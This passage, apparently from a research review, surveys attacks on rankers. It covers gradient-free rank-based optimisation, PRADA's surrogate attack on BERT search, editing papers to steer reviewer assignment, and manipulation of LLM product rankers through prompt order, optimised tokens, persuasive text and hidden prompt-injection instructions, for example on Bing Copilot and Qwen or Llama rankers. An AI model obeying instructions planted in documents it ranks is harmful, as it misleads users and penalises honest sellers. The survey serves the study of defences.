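NES and SPSA turn each list into a number before they estimate a gradient. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) shows how to optimize without that number. It assumes a ranking oracle, which takes several trial inputs and returns the best ones, ranked by a function whose values stay hidden. In the paper's application, people rank generated images from best to worst, and the method uses those rankings to improve the next batch.

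Suppose a seller can edit A's vector, (1, 0), and wants to raise A's score for the query (1, 0.5). The seller tries four versions of A, and the ranker sorts them from best to worst.

| Change to A | Hidden score | Place among the four |
|---|---|---|
| First number up by 0.1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Second number up by 0.1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Second number down by 0.1 | 0.95 | 3 |
| First number down by 0.1 | 0.90 | 4 |

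The four versions form six pairs. For each pair, the seller subtracts the change that did worse from the change that did better, then averages the six results to get (0.1, 0.033). The best direction is that of the query itself, (1, 0.5). The estimate is only about 8 degrees off, although the seller never saw a score.

ZO-RankSGD, the algorithm of Tang and colleagues, ranks random changes to the input, estimates a direction from the ranking, takes a step in that direction and repeats. Ranking m trials in full gives m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, but these give less information than the same number of independent comparisons because each trial appears in many of them. If the hidden function behind the ranking is smooth, the smallest gradient over T rounds is, on average, at most proportional to √(d/T), where d is the number of values in the input. An input with four times as many values therefore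 needs about four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, analyses a simpler method. In each round it averages the best quarter of the random changes, subtracts the average of the worst quarter, and moves in that direction. Ye proves that the number of queries grows at the same rate as in the best known guarantees for methods that see the function's actual values. This holds even when the function is noisy, provided it is smooth and its gradients aren't too large. In theory, then, an attacker who can rank their trials but can't see the scores needs at most a constant factor more queries than those guarantees give. The number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

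A full ranking can also be more useful than a set of separate comparisons. In the table above, a seller who compares each change only with its opposite learns to raise both numbers, but not which one matters more. The complete order also puts "first up" above "second up" and "first down" below "second down". Curvature in the score adds the same amount to a change and its opposite, so it could explain either of these results alone but not both together. The first number must therefore matter at least as much as the second.

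Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, work out how many trials an attacker or optimiser needs, all sent in one batch, to find the direction of the gradient to within a small angle a (in radians). With d inputs, comparing opposites alone takes a number of trials proportional to d/a. Adding the comparisons across pairs reduces this to about d + √(d/a), apart from constants and logarithms, if the curvature is nearly the same in all directions. For 10,000 inputs and an angle of 0.0001, the first formula gives 100 million and the second about 20,000. However, they also prove that full rankings have no such advantage in the worst case when the curvature can be arbitrarily strong compared with the slope.

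The saving would be smaller in image search, where an attacker needs only a rough direction. For the 3,072 numbers in the coarse product search and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the formulas give roughly 31,000 and 3,200 queries. The constants could change both figures considerably, but neither figure suggests that 1,000 queries are enough to find the gradient accurately even once. NES and SPSA still make progress because a step helps whenever it points roughly the right way.

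These theorems also assume a kind of feedback that a Query Attack doesn't provide. The algorithms need trial images sorted by how close each comes to the attacker's goal, but an image search sorts products for one search image. The attacker can sort the trials by short-range correlation, but with five candidates this measure has only 11 possible values. Many trials therefore tie, and the measure changes in jumps, while the proofs require a smooth function. The theory fits a Candidate Attack better if the ranker is pointwise and the attacker can get several versions of one item ranked side by side. Their order then reflects the item's score, which is usually close to smooth. Even so, such a ranking only helps the attacker raise or lower that one item, and doesn't show how to put several rivals in a set order.

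### Learning a surrogate ranker

An attacker can also train a surrogate model to imitate the ranker, then use the surrogate's gradients. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to text search. It attacks a BERT ranker whose scores and gradients are hidden, and raises one document at a time by replacing some of its words with synonyms.

The attacker first sends the ranker a large set of queries and records the order in which it returns 100 documents for each. The attacker then trains a second BERT model, the surrogate, to separate the top document, treated as relevant, from the other 99, treated as irrelevant. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find the words that matter most, up to 50 in a web page or 20 in a short passage, and the direction in which to change each word's vector. For each word in turn, the attacker picks the synonym that best fits that direction,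 submits the changed document to the real ranker, and keeps the synonym only if the document's rank improves.

The test covered 200 queries for web pages and 200 for passages. Each query had nine documents that started between 11th and 100th place. Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. The table shows the share of documents that rose by at least one place.

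| Version of the attack | Web pages | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random words instead of the surrogate's choice | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Random directions instead of the surrogate's gradients | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| No rank checks | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| Random directions and no rank checks | 5.8% | 10.6% |

The rank checks contribute much more than the surrogate's gradients. With the checks kept, replacing the gradient directions with random ones lowered the success rate by only 2.0 percentage points on web pages and 1.2 on passages. Removing the checks cut it by more than half on web pages and by nearly half on passages. PRADA's success is therefore mostly evidence for trial and error with rank feedback. These results don't show that the surrogate is useless, because the version with random directions still used it to choose the words. No tested version kept the rank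 checks but dropped both uses of the surrogate.

This seriously challenges the idea that flat feedback stops a search, at least for a single document. Any rise in rank counts as success, so the attacker doesn't have to produce an exact order. The list of 100 documents also gives the target many close neighbours to overtake, so small changes in its score often change its rank.

An attack can still discard useful edits when the rank doesn't change. Suppose the document just above the target leads it by 0.10, and three synonyms would each raise the target's score by 0.04. Together they would put the target ahead, but the attack tests them one at a time and discards each because none changes the rank alone. A beam search, which keeps several partial edits at once, might avoid some of these losses.

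The success rate also doesn't measure how far a document climbs. A newer comparison suggests that PRADA's documents don't climb very far. In *Led to Mislead* (2026), Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues ran PRADA's published code against MiniLM, a smaller neural ranker, on passages that started between 51st and 100th place. Only 59.8 per cent of the passages rose at all, and 1.2 per cent reached the top ten. PAT, another attack that relies on a surrogate, lowered its passages by 3.3 places on average.

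Bigdeli and colleagues argue that surrogates fail when their design or training data differ too much from the real ranker's. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the ranker, the starting positions and the length of the list all differ from those in the original PRADA test. PRADA also makes only small changes to existing words, while several of the more successful attacks insert whole sentences.

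Their own method, CRAFT, trains a large language model to write a sentence that raises a document's rank when inserted into it. To produce training examples, a language model reads the top five results and proposes sentences, and the ranker returns the document's new position after each insertion. The language model then revises its best attempts for up to five rounds. This search is also gradient-free, because the ranker returns only the order of the documents.

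It worked far better than random search did on image rankings. With the best sentence for each document, 62.2 per cent of the passages that started between 51st and 100th reached the top ten, as did 29.1 per cent of those that started in the last five places out of 1,000. In a separate test of the trained model, the figures were 44.5 and 22.2 per cent. The proposals were already related to the query, so the search didn't have to find a useful direction from the rankings alone.

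These results also depend on continued access to the ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues write that the trained model needs no further queries, but in their published procedure, the attack tests every proposed sentence on the ranker and keeps the one that gives the best rank. The reported success therefore comes from both good proposals and another round of trial and error.

Both text studies raise a single document for a single query, but surrogates have done much worse when the goal is a full order. Zhou and colleagues used white-box access to build edits for five Fashion-MNIST candidates on one network, then tried them on others. The edits scored 0.377 on the first network but −0.003 on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. For a larger network, ResNet-18, the score fell from 0.268 to 0.016. They think each network arranges the pictures differently in its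 shared space, so an edit that puts five candidates in order on one network has no particular effect on their order in another. But they did not train these surrogates to imitate the target's lists, as PRADA does, and a surrogate trained that way might transfer better.

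## Choosing and excluding reviewers by editing a paper

Large conferences match papers to reviewers with software that scores how well each reviewer's past work fits each submission. An author who wants a lenient reviewer, or wants to avoid a strict one, therefore has a motive to edit the paper until the scores change. This is a Query Attack on text, where the paper is the query and the reviewers are the candidates, so one edit changes every reviewer's score. Text also restricts the attacker more than images do, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, and the result still has to read like a paper.

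In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) call choosing or excluding reviewers by editing a paper "significantly more challenging" than attacking a classifier, because the attacker also has to consider the effects on competing reviewers. They attacked Autobid, an open-source assignment system that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, used in 2017 and 2018.

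### From word counts to reviewer scores

Autobid extracts the text of a submitted PDF, drops common words such as "the", reduces the rest to their stems and counts them. A topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which has learned a set of topics from the reviewers' past papers, then estimates the mixture of topics that best fits the counts. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A cryptography topic, for example, would give "cipher" a high probability and "malware" a low one. The topics' shares in a mixture can't be negative and add up to 1, so raising one share lowers at least one other.

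The system also computes a mixture for each reviewer from their past papers. The reviewer's score is the dot product of their mixture and the submitted paper's. Suppose a paper's mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the author adds words typical of topic one until that topic's share reaches 0.6. If the other two topics keep their proportions, the new mixture is (0.6, 0.24, 0.16).

| Reviewer | Mixture | Score before | Score after |
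|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.480 | 0.564 |
| Bystander | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.420 | 0.456 |
| Rival | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.340 | 0.312 |

The new mixture is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 of pure topic one, so each reviewer's new score is 0.8 times their old score plus 0.2 times their share of topic one. A reviewer's score rises if their share of topic one is larger than their old score, whether or not the author wants it to. The target's score rises by 0.084, but the target's lead over the bystander grows by only 0.048. The bystander's mixture is a weighted average of the other two reviewers' mixtures, so no edit can put the bystander first.

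### Searching over word counts

Eisenhofer and colleagues let the attacker name some reviewers to select and others to reject. The attack succeeds if every selected reviewer is assigned to the paper and no rejected reviewer is. The order of the assigned reviewers doesn't matter.

Even a white-box attacker, who has the trained model and the reviewers' past papers, can't just use projected gradient descent here. LDA estimates a paper's mixture of topics by probabilistic inference, so the attacker has no ready gradient for the word counts and no explicit boundary where one reviewer overtakes another. Single words usually have little effect, so the attacker has to change many of them. Earlier work also showed that manipulating this inference is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, though a search can still succeed on most real papers.

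The attack uses beam search, which keeps several versions of the word counts at once (here eight) instead of one, as a simple hill climb does. In each round, it produces many new versions by adding or removing a batch of words, then draws the next eight at random, favoring better ones. A version that looks slightly worse can therefore stay in the search and lead to a better one later.

For each reviewer the attacker wants to select, the loss is the reviewer's rank times 1 minus their score. A reviewer in eighth place with a score of 0.40 adds 8 × 0.60 = 4.8. If the score rises to 0.45 and the rank stays the same, the loss falls to 4.4. The search can therefore detect progress even when the ranking doesn't change, which a search based on ranked lists alone cannot do. For a reviewer the attacker wants to exclude, the loss falls as the reviewer moves down towards tenth place.

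The search handles competing reviewers by choosing words that distinguish them from one another. It gives each reviewer a list of words typical of that person's work. To raise a target reviewer's rank, it picks random groups of reviewers who rank near the target. It adds words that are on the target's list but on none of the group's, or removes words that are on all of the group's lists but not on the target's. This is the word-count version of moving an input along the difference between two candidates instead of along the target's own vector. To reject a reviewer, the search adds the second kind of word and removes the first.

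The attacker still has to produce a paper with the new word counts. Adding a reference or sentence that contains a desired word also adds other words, which shift the scores too. The attack therefore alternates between searching for better counts and editing the paper to match them as closely as it can. After each edit, it counts the words again and resumes the search from there. If it can't make the desired change to a word's count, it avoids that word in the next search.

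Some edits change the visible wording, some change how the file encodes characters, and some change what software extracts from the file without changing what a person reads. Alternation helped even with these hidden edits, which allow almost any change to the counts. In a test on targets that needed at most 1,000 word changes, 77 per cent of attacks succeeded after a single pass and 100 per cent after more rounds.

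### How the cost grows with the number of reviewers

The main simulation used the symposium's committee of 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers, and assigned five reviewers to each paper. Reviewers targeted for selection initially ranked 6th to 10th, and those targeted for rejection ranked in the top five. When any number of hidden edits was allowed, 99.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The table gives the median number of words added or removed. An unedited paper had 7,649 words on average.

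| Method | Select one reviewer | Reject one reviewer | Replace one with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 704 | 1,032 | 2,059 |
| Hill climbing | 1,652 | 2,255 | 5,526 |

Hill climbing added words from the target's topics without checking which other reviewers shared them. It needed more than twice as many changes as the beam search and succeeded in 92.2 per cent of attacks. The beam search avoided rivals' words, which probably explains part of the difference, but it also kept more versions at once, and no test separated the two effects.

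Rejecting a reviewer took more changes than selecting one. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that reviewers near the top share many topics with their neighbours, which makes lowering one without lowering the others hard.

In another test, the attacker selected up to five nearby reviewers at once.

| Reviewers selected | Median words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,136 | 99% |
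| 3 | 1,636 | 95% |
| 4 | 3,145 | 92% |
| 5 | 5,968 | 65% |

The amount of editing needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers selected, up to three, then nearly doubles with each further one. An attacker who selects four reviewers leaves one place open to anyone, while one who selects all five must also keep out the other 160. When the attacker also had to reject two named reviewers, the success rate for selecting five fell to 50 per cent.

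These results support the claim that coordinating several candidates is harder than moving one, but not the broader claim that rankings are harder to attack than classifiers. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that changing a few words can fool a neural text classifier, while LDA is comparatively robust, but the two systems differ in both task and model. A fairer test would attack a classifier built on the same topic mixtures.

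The success rate stayed between 98.0 and 98.9 per cent for committees of 100 to 500 reviewers, and the number of changes hardly varied. A larger committee means more competition, but it probably also brings the scores near the top closer together, so the target reviewer's score has to change less.

The high success rates depend on hidden edits. For targets that needed at most 1,000 changes, attacks using only visible edits succeeded 41 per cent of the time under a modest limit on edits, and 67 per cent under a limit four times as high. To test whether readers noticed the modest edits, 21 security researchers each read one paper. One of the 12 who read a manipulated version rated it as suspicious, as did two of the nine who read an original. The study is too small to estimate a detection rate, but it suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to catch such edits.

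### Attacking without access to the model

A real author can't normally inspect a conference's topic model, so Eisenhofer and colleagues tested a black-box attacker who knows how Autobid works and who is on the committee. The attacker collects the members' published papers and trains surrogate topic models on them. LDA can produce quite different topics each time it is trained, even on the same papers, so the attacker edits the paper until the attack succeeds on several surrogates at once.

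This attack selected a reviewer in up to 90 per cent of cases and rejected one in up to 81 per cent. Using eight surrogates instead of one raised the median number of changed words from 1,990 to 7,556, about the length of a whole paper. The test again relied on hidden edits because few authors could make that many visible changes without ruining the text.

The attacker didn't need the conference's own training papers. Averaged over the three goals, the success rate was 78.0 per cent when the surrogates used exactly the same papers as the conference and 82.8 per cent when they shared none with it. In a separate test of 100 edited papers on eight versions of the target system, 96 worked on at least four versions, but only 34 worked on all eight.

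Surrogates worked far better here than in the image-search experiments, where edits made for one network had almost no effect on the order of five products in another. The goal was easier because the attack only had to move one reviewer into or out of the top five, not produce an exact order. Using eight surrogates also favours edits that don't depend on the quirks of one model.

### When the reviewer helps the author

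Machine-learning conferences have largely moved from topic models to neural embeddings. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) attacks SPECTER, a widely used network that turns a paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. Conferences score a reviewer by the cosine similarity between the submission's vector and those of the reviewer's past papers, taking either the average or the highest value.

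In this attack, an author and a reviewer work together. The author edits the abstract (a Query Attack), and the reviewer removes past papers from their profile until only the one most similar to the submission is left (a Candidate Attack). Editing the abstract changes every reviewer's score, but the profile change affects only that reviewer's, which avoids some of the difficulty with bystanders.

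Hsieh and colleagues tested the attack on 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. A language model edited the abstracts.

| Reviewer's original place | Reached first place | Reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 67% |

In 25 further attacks, people supervised the edits to keep the abstracts coherent, and 92 per cent of the reviewers rose from 101st place to the top five. Removing past papers without the author's help moved 41 per cent of reviewers from 101st place into the top five. Editing only the abstract moved 32 per cent there when the system averaged the similarities and 49 per cent when it used the highest one. Combining the two edits worked much better than either alone.

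The attackers also had good feedback, because SPECTER is public and they could compute the similarities themselves without submitting trial papers to the conference. They didn't know who would review that year, but the previous year's public list was a useful substitute. For reviewers with the same original rank, the ranks after the attack in the two years had correlations between 0.62 and 0.93.

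Hsieh and colleagues contrast their success rate of about 92 per cent with the rate of less than 70 per cent that Eisenhofer and colleagues achieved with visible edits. The difference doesn't prove that embeddings are easier to fool than topic models, because Hsieh and colleagues' attack had a cooperating reviewer and a public model, and it never tried to choose several reviewers or exclude any. In a study of their attack with 58 researchers, readers called 24 per cent of the manipulated abstracts inconsistent with the paper, against 6 per cent of the control abstracts, although nobody suspected an attack.

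### Why the top scorers may not get the paper

Both studies mainly measure whether a reviewer reaches the top five by score. A real conference also limits how many papers each reviewer gets. It usually looks for the assignment with the highest total score that stays within those limits, gives every paper enough reviewers, and avoids conflicts of interest.

Suppose only the target and the bystander are available in the topic example, and each can review one paper. The author's edited paper gives the target a score of 0.564 and the bystander 0.456. A second submission has the mixture (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives the target 0.73 and the bystander 0.52.

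| Assignment | Total score |
|---|---|
| Target reviews the edited paper, bystander the other | 0.564 + 0.52 = 1.084 |
| Bystander reviews the edited paper, target the other | 0.456 + 0.73 = 1.186 |

The edited paper gets the bystander, although the target ranks first for it. To get the target, the author has to raise the target's lead on this paper above its lead of 0.21 on the other paper. If the author does this by adding words from topic one, that topic's share has to exceed 0.81, compared with 0.6 in the first example. The author usually can't calculate the required lead because other people's submissions are confidential.

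Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this effect with 200 to 1,000 competing submissions, five reviewers per paper and up to ten papers per reviewer. The success rate fell slightly as the number of submissions grew, and attacks that gave the target a larger lead succeeded more often. The plotted rates were roughly 40 to 90 per cent, well below the 99.7 per cent without workload limits. Hsieh and colleagues left workload limits and conflicts of interest out of their tests, so their success rates measure changes in rank rather than actual assignments.

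Workload limits can also help an attacker, because some papers then go to reviewers who aren't among the top scorers. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) simulated a conference with 2,483 reviewers and three reviewers per paper. When everyone was honest, most assignments went to reviewers ranked first through seventh, not only to the top three.

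They then studied bids, in which reviewers declare the papers they would like to review. A dishonest reviewer bid eagerly for one paper only. For reviewers who originally ranked between 16th and 31st, the chance of getting the paper rose from zero to over 70 per cent. Even those ranked 2,048th or lower had a 40 per cent chance. Making no other bids probably helped, because it lowered the reviewer's scores for competing papers. In the example above, if the target's score for the other submission fell from 0.73 to 0.60, the edited paper would get the target without further edits.

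### Assignment systems and defences in 2025 and 2026

The basic design has changed little, but the scores now come from richer models. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes current systems as combining bids with text scores from embeddings such as SPECTER, then solving the assignment problem under workload limits. It puts the latest NeurIPS cycle at more than 21,000 submissions.

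Newer proposals try to describe expertise in more detail. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) condenses each reviewer's recent publications into a keyword profile and trains an embedding model to match papers to profiles. *Beyond Paper-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that shortlists reviewers using embeddings and profiles, then has several language models score them against written criteria. *MERIT* (2026) uses language models to judge expertise criterion by criterion and turns those judgements into training data. All three mainly aim to improve matching. A second scoring stage might also make an attack harder, because the edits to a paper would have to work against both stages.

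As a defence, Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced ordinary text extraction with optical character recognition, which reads the page as an image. Hidden edits then failed completely, but visible ones worked as well as before. Recognition took 56 seconds per paper instead of 0.14. At that speed, one machine would need about 13 days for 20,000 submissions, though a conference could split the work among many machines.

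Hsieh and colleagues recommend defending against embedding attacks by making reviewers keep more past papers in their profiles and by averaging the similarities instead of taking the highest. Longer profiles lowered the attack's success rate, but they can stop honest reviewers from showing that their interests have changed. After the researchers reported the problem, the affected conference platform introduced safeguards, which a major AI conference has used.

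Removing bids, as the computer-vision conference CVPR has done, prevents bid manipulation but makes the text scores matter more. Where bids remain, collusion is hard to detect. Xing and Brian report that strangers now recruit one another on public platforms to bid for each other's papers. In their simulation, no detector scored above 0.322 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect detection. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) presents tests for groups already under suspicion, but finds that a simple search for hidden groups in a large reviewer pool would take too much computation to be practical.

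Random assignment can work without detecting manipulators. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) build on earlier methods that cap the probability of any reviewer getting any given paper. The system computes probabilities that respect the cap and the workload limits, then draws the assignment from them. It also penalizes having two people review each other's papers if they bid for them, and having past co-authors review the same paper. It handled over 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes.

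The cap works somewhat like a certificate, because it holds for every possible edit. If it is 50 per cent, no edit can give an author more than an even chance of getting a chosen reviewer, however high that reviewer's score. The chance of getting all five chosen reviewers can't exceed 50 per cent either, and would be only about 3 per cent if the five draws were independent. The cap also makes good matches less certain. Xing and Brian cite a loss of 5 to 15 per cent in assignment quality, while Hsieh and colleagues say that tests and real deployments found very little loss.

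The cap protects less well against an author who wants to avoid someone. It sets no minimum probability, so an edit can still reduce a strict reviewer's chance to zero. With five reviewers per paper and a cap of 50 per cent, at least ten people must have some chance of getting the paper, so the author generally has to push the strict reviewer below tenth place instead of fifth. But even without an edit, that reviewer would have at most a 50 per cent chance of getting the paper.

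## When a language model reads all the candidates together

A large language model that ranks products usually gets the shopper's request and every product description in one prompt, then returns a ranked list. One seller's text can therefore affect where the model ranks another seller's product. Conference software, by contrast, scores each reviewer separately.

### How one description can change a rival's score

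A pointwise ranker calculates candidate j's score from only the query and that candidate's own text, c_j. A listwise ranker's score has the form

s_j(c_1, c_2, …, c_n)

where c_1 to c_n are the texts of all n candidates, in the order in which the model reads them. (The query also affects the score, but it stays fixed here.) Changing any of these texts can change s_j, and so can putting the same texts in a different order. Many language models write out the ranked list without reporting scores, and s_j is then an implicit score that would produce the same list.

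A pairwise ranker compares two candidates at a time and combines the results into a full order. Editing candidate A can change its comparisons with B and C, but not the comparison between B and C.

Suppose B leads A by 0.1, and A's seller adds a sentence comparing the two products. With a pointwise ranker, the sentence might raise A's score by 0.04, which leaves A behind. With a listwise ranker, it might also lower B's score by 0.07, so the margin changes by 0.11 and A takes the lead. But the sentence can also backfire if it praises a feature that both products have, because it may then raise B's score too.

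*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports that promoting one product made Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, recommend a rival less often. The researchers put two invented cameras on web pages and asked Bing for a recommendation. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both. After they added hidden instructions to one camera's page and left the other page unchanged, Bing recommended the first camera 2.5 times as often as the second. Bing had already been recommending the first camera every time, so the gap came from recommending the second less often.

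The attacking text didn't have to be on the page it promoted. In another test, Nestaas and colleagues used one page to promote an invented news site on a different page and to suppress all the other news sites. This worked in at most 25 per cent of trials on Bing, most often when the attacking page was last in the search results.

### Changing the order without changing any text

*Ranked by Position* measures how much a candidate's place in the prompt matters. Its main test uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that the researchers trained to rank 25 films for a user. The model is causal, meaning it processes each word using only the words before it. A film's score is the average log-probability the model gives to the words in its description. The first film's score therefore can't depend on the other 24, while the last film's can depend on all of them.

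The researchers moved one film through all 25 places in the prompt and kept the other films in the same order. They chose films with no rating in the user's later history, so the test treats these films as irrelevant. The film's average rank in the output differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst positions, and it ranked best when it came early in the prompt but not first. They repeated the test with a position-invariant ranker, which restricts how candidates' texts interact and gives every candidate the same position numbers. The difference shrank to 0.06 places.

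An attacker can exploit this by trying several orders. In the study, a target counts as promoted if its average rank over 50 random orders is outside the top five but at least one order the attacker tries puts it in the top five. The table shows the share of targets promoted with 50 tries, with nDCG@10 in brackets. nDCG@10 measures how well the ranker places relevant items in the top ten, where 1 is perfect.

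| Ranker | Films | Books | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 12.0% (0.829) | 48.0% (0.618) | 29.7% (0.449) |
| Causal, trained for consistency | 0.7% (0.777) | 6.7% (0.552) | 4.7% (0.424) |
| Position-invariant | 0.0% (0.784) | 0.0% (0.510) | 0.3% (0.424) |

The consistency training penalizes the model for scoring the same candidates differently when their order changes. This removes most of the vulnerability, and the position-invariant design removes nearly all of it, but both make the rankings worse, especially for books. Simpler remedies barely helped. The promoted share for films was still 11.7 per cent after training on shuffled lists without the penalty, and between 12 and 13 per cent with each of five differently worded instructions to ignore the order.

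Random search did poorly on image rankings, but the task is much easier here. The result depends a lot on the target's own position, and there are only 25 possible positions. Fifty random orders cover about 22 of them on average. A single random order promoted 2.3 per cent of the films, compared with 12.0 per cent for the best of 50.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Across eight causal models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of targets promoted reached 57 per cent for books. A developer can estimate the risk without running the attack by shuffling the candidates and measuring how well the resulting rankings agree. Across 24 combinations of model and product type, Kendall's tau, which measures this agreement, had a correlation of −0.974 with the share of targets promoted. The correlation remained −0.776 after the researchers allowed for differences between product types.

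This attack requires control over the order of the input. Someone who sends lists to a shared ranking service has that control, but an ordinary seller on a shopping site usually doesn't, because sellers can normally change only their own descriptions.

### Optimized tokens and persuasive text

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to choose words for the target's description. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rank Anything First (RAF), which adds 30 tokens to that description one at a time. RAF's main loss is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with the target's name. For each new token, RAF uses gradients to shortlist 512 options. It then adds each option's loss to a penalty for unnatural wording and picks one at random, favouring those with a low total.

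The loss ignores the order of the other products, so RAF's goal is close to a targeted attack on a classifier.

Xing and colleagues tested RAF on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using books, cameras and coffee machines. Across the twelve combinations of model and product, the target's average rank was between 2.36 and 5.33, with a mean of 3.65. Two older token attacks, StealthRank and STS, had means of 5.66 and 6.23. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that an unedited product would average 5.5, the middle of a list of ten. If that assumption is right, STS made its targets rank worse in all twelve tests.

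In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways to promote an item under the same conditions. They took 83 lists of seven to ten items and used each of the 729 items as a target in turn. For each target, they shuffled the list into ten orders and took the median rank before and after the edit. The gain is the number of places the target rises, divided by the largest possible rise in a list of that length. The table shows some of the results on Llama-3.1-8B.

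| Method | What the attacker uses | Average gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | The ranks after each trial edit | 0.179 | 24% |
| Content Improvement | A general rewriting prompt | 0.125 | 22% |
| Quotes | A prompt to add quotations | 0.105 | 15% |
| Zero-Shot | One request for persuasive text | 0.053 | 7% |
| StealthRank | The model's gradients | 0.031 | 10% |
| RAF | The model's gradients | 0.026 | 6% |

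TAP is a black-box search in which a language model proposes persuasive additions and the attack develops the ones that rank best. It needed only 74 calls to the ranker per target on average, and the rewriting methods needed none. Both approaches beat the gradient-based attacks, but TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

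TAP had one advantage in this comparison because it could test its text with the ranking prompt used in the final evaluation, while RAF and StealthRank optimized their tokens with other prompts. The rewriting methods lacked this advantage, so their lead suggests that persuasive text carries over to an unfamiliar prompt better than optimized tokens do. An attacker who knows the prompt might still do better with gradients.

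Prompts and other test conditions can change the results greatly. RAF's own results for Llama-3.1-8B correspond to a gain of about 0.20 if unedited products average 5.5. With the same product collection and model, no method in the benchmark gained more than 0.07. Nimase and colleagues also scored one set of StealthRank texts with two evaluation scripts, and the average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's original script and 0.05 with the benchmark's.

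These results count against the claim that rankings are harder to attack, at least when the attacker wants to promote a single item. An attacker can make progress without gradients, and a seller can gain with one ordinary rewrite. But TAP's average gain amounts to only 1.6 places in a list of ten, and three-quarters of its targets did not reach first place. The benchmark doesn't test whether persuasive text can put several chosen items in a set order.

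Nimase and colleagues also tried the same edited texts on a model that scores each item alone, and the results don't show that listwise rankers are harder to attack than pointwise ones. With the pointwise model, TAP's gain fell from 0.179 to 0.129, and adding quotations went from a gain of 0.105 to a loss of 0.103. But the gain from adding a summary written for a language model rose from 0.079 to 0.288. The two rankers are different models and respond to different features of the text, so this test can't isolate the effect of reading the candidates together.

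### Direct instructions in a document

An attacker can also put instructions to the ranker in a document, which is known as prompt injection. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues, using two kinds of instruction. One tells the model to choose the attacked document, and the other redefines relevance so that the document qualifies.

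The tests covered pairwise ranking, listwise ranking of four documents, and setwise ranking, in which the model picks the best of a small group. Each attack targeted a document that the model hadn't put first. The table shows how often adding the instruction that redefines relevance to the end of that document moved it to first place.

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
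| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better. One exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on which the pairwise attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Reading more candidates together didn't protect the largest models. For the smaller Qwen3 models in the table, the type of ranking mattered a lot, with setwise ranking the easiest to attack and pairwise the hardest. The study didn't test pointwise ranking, so it provides no evidence on whether that would have been safer.

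The success rates are much higher than those in GEO-BENCH, but the tests differ. A target in a list of four has only three rivals to outrank, and these attacks give the model explicit instructions instead of trying to make the product sound better.

Attacks on Flan-T5, an older family of models, succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time on average in the pairwise and setwise tests. Flan-T5 has an encoder, a separate component that processes the whole input in both directions before the model writes an answer. Yin and colleagues think this design explains the resistance, but Flan-T5's training also differs from that of the other models. In the listwise tests, Flan-T5 never produced a valid list, with or without an attack, so the attacks' recorded success rate of zero there isn't evidence of resistance.

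A second experiment measured the damage to search results. A keyword search supplied 100 documents per query, and the researchers added the instruction to every irrelevant one before a language model reordered them. When the instruction was a direct order to choose the attacked document, placed at the end, nDCG@10 for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.73 to 0.07. The original keyword ranking scored 0.51, so the results were far worse than if no language model had reordered them. The larger Flan-T5 model's score stayed at 0.69.

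### Detecting attacks and protecting honest sellers

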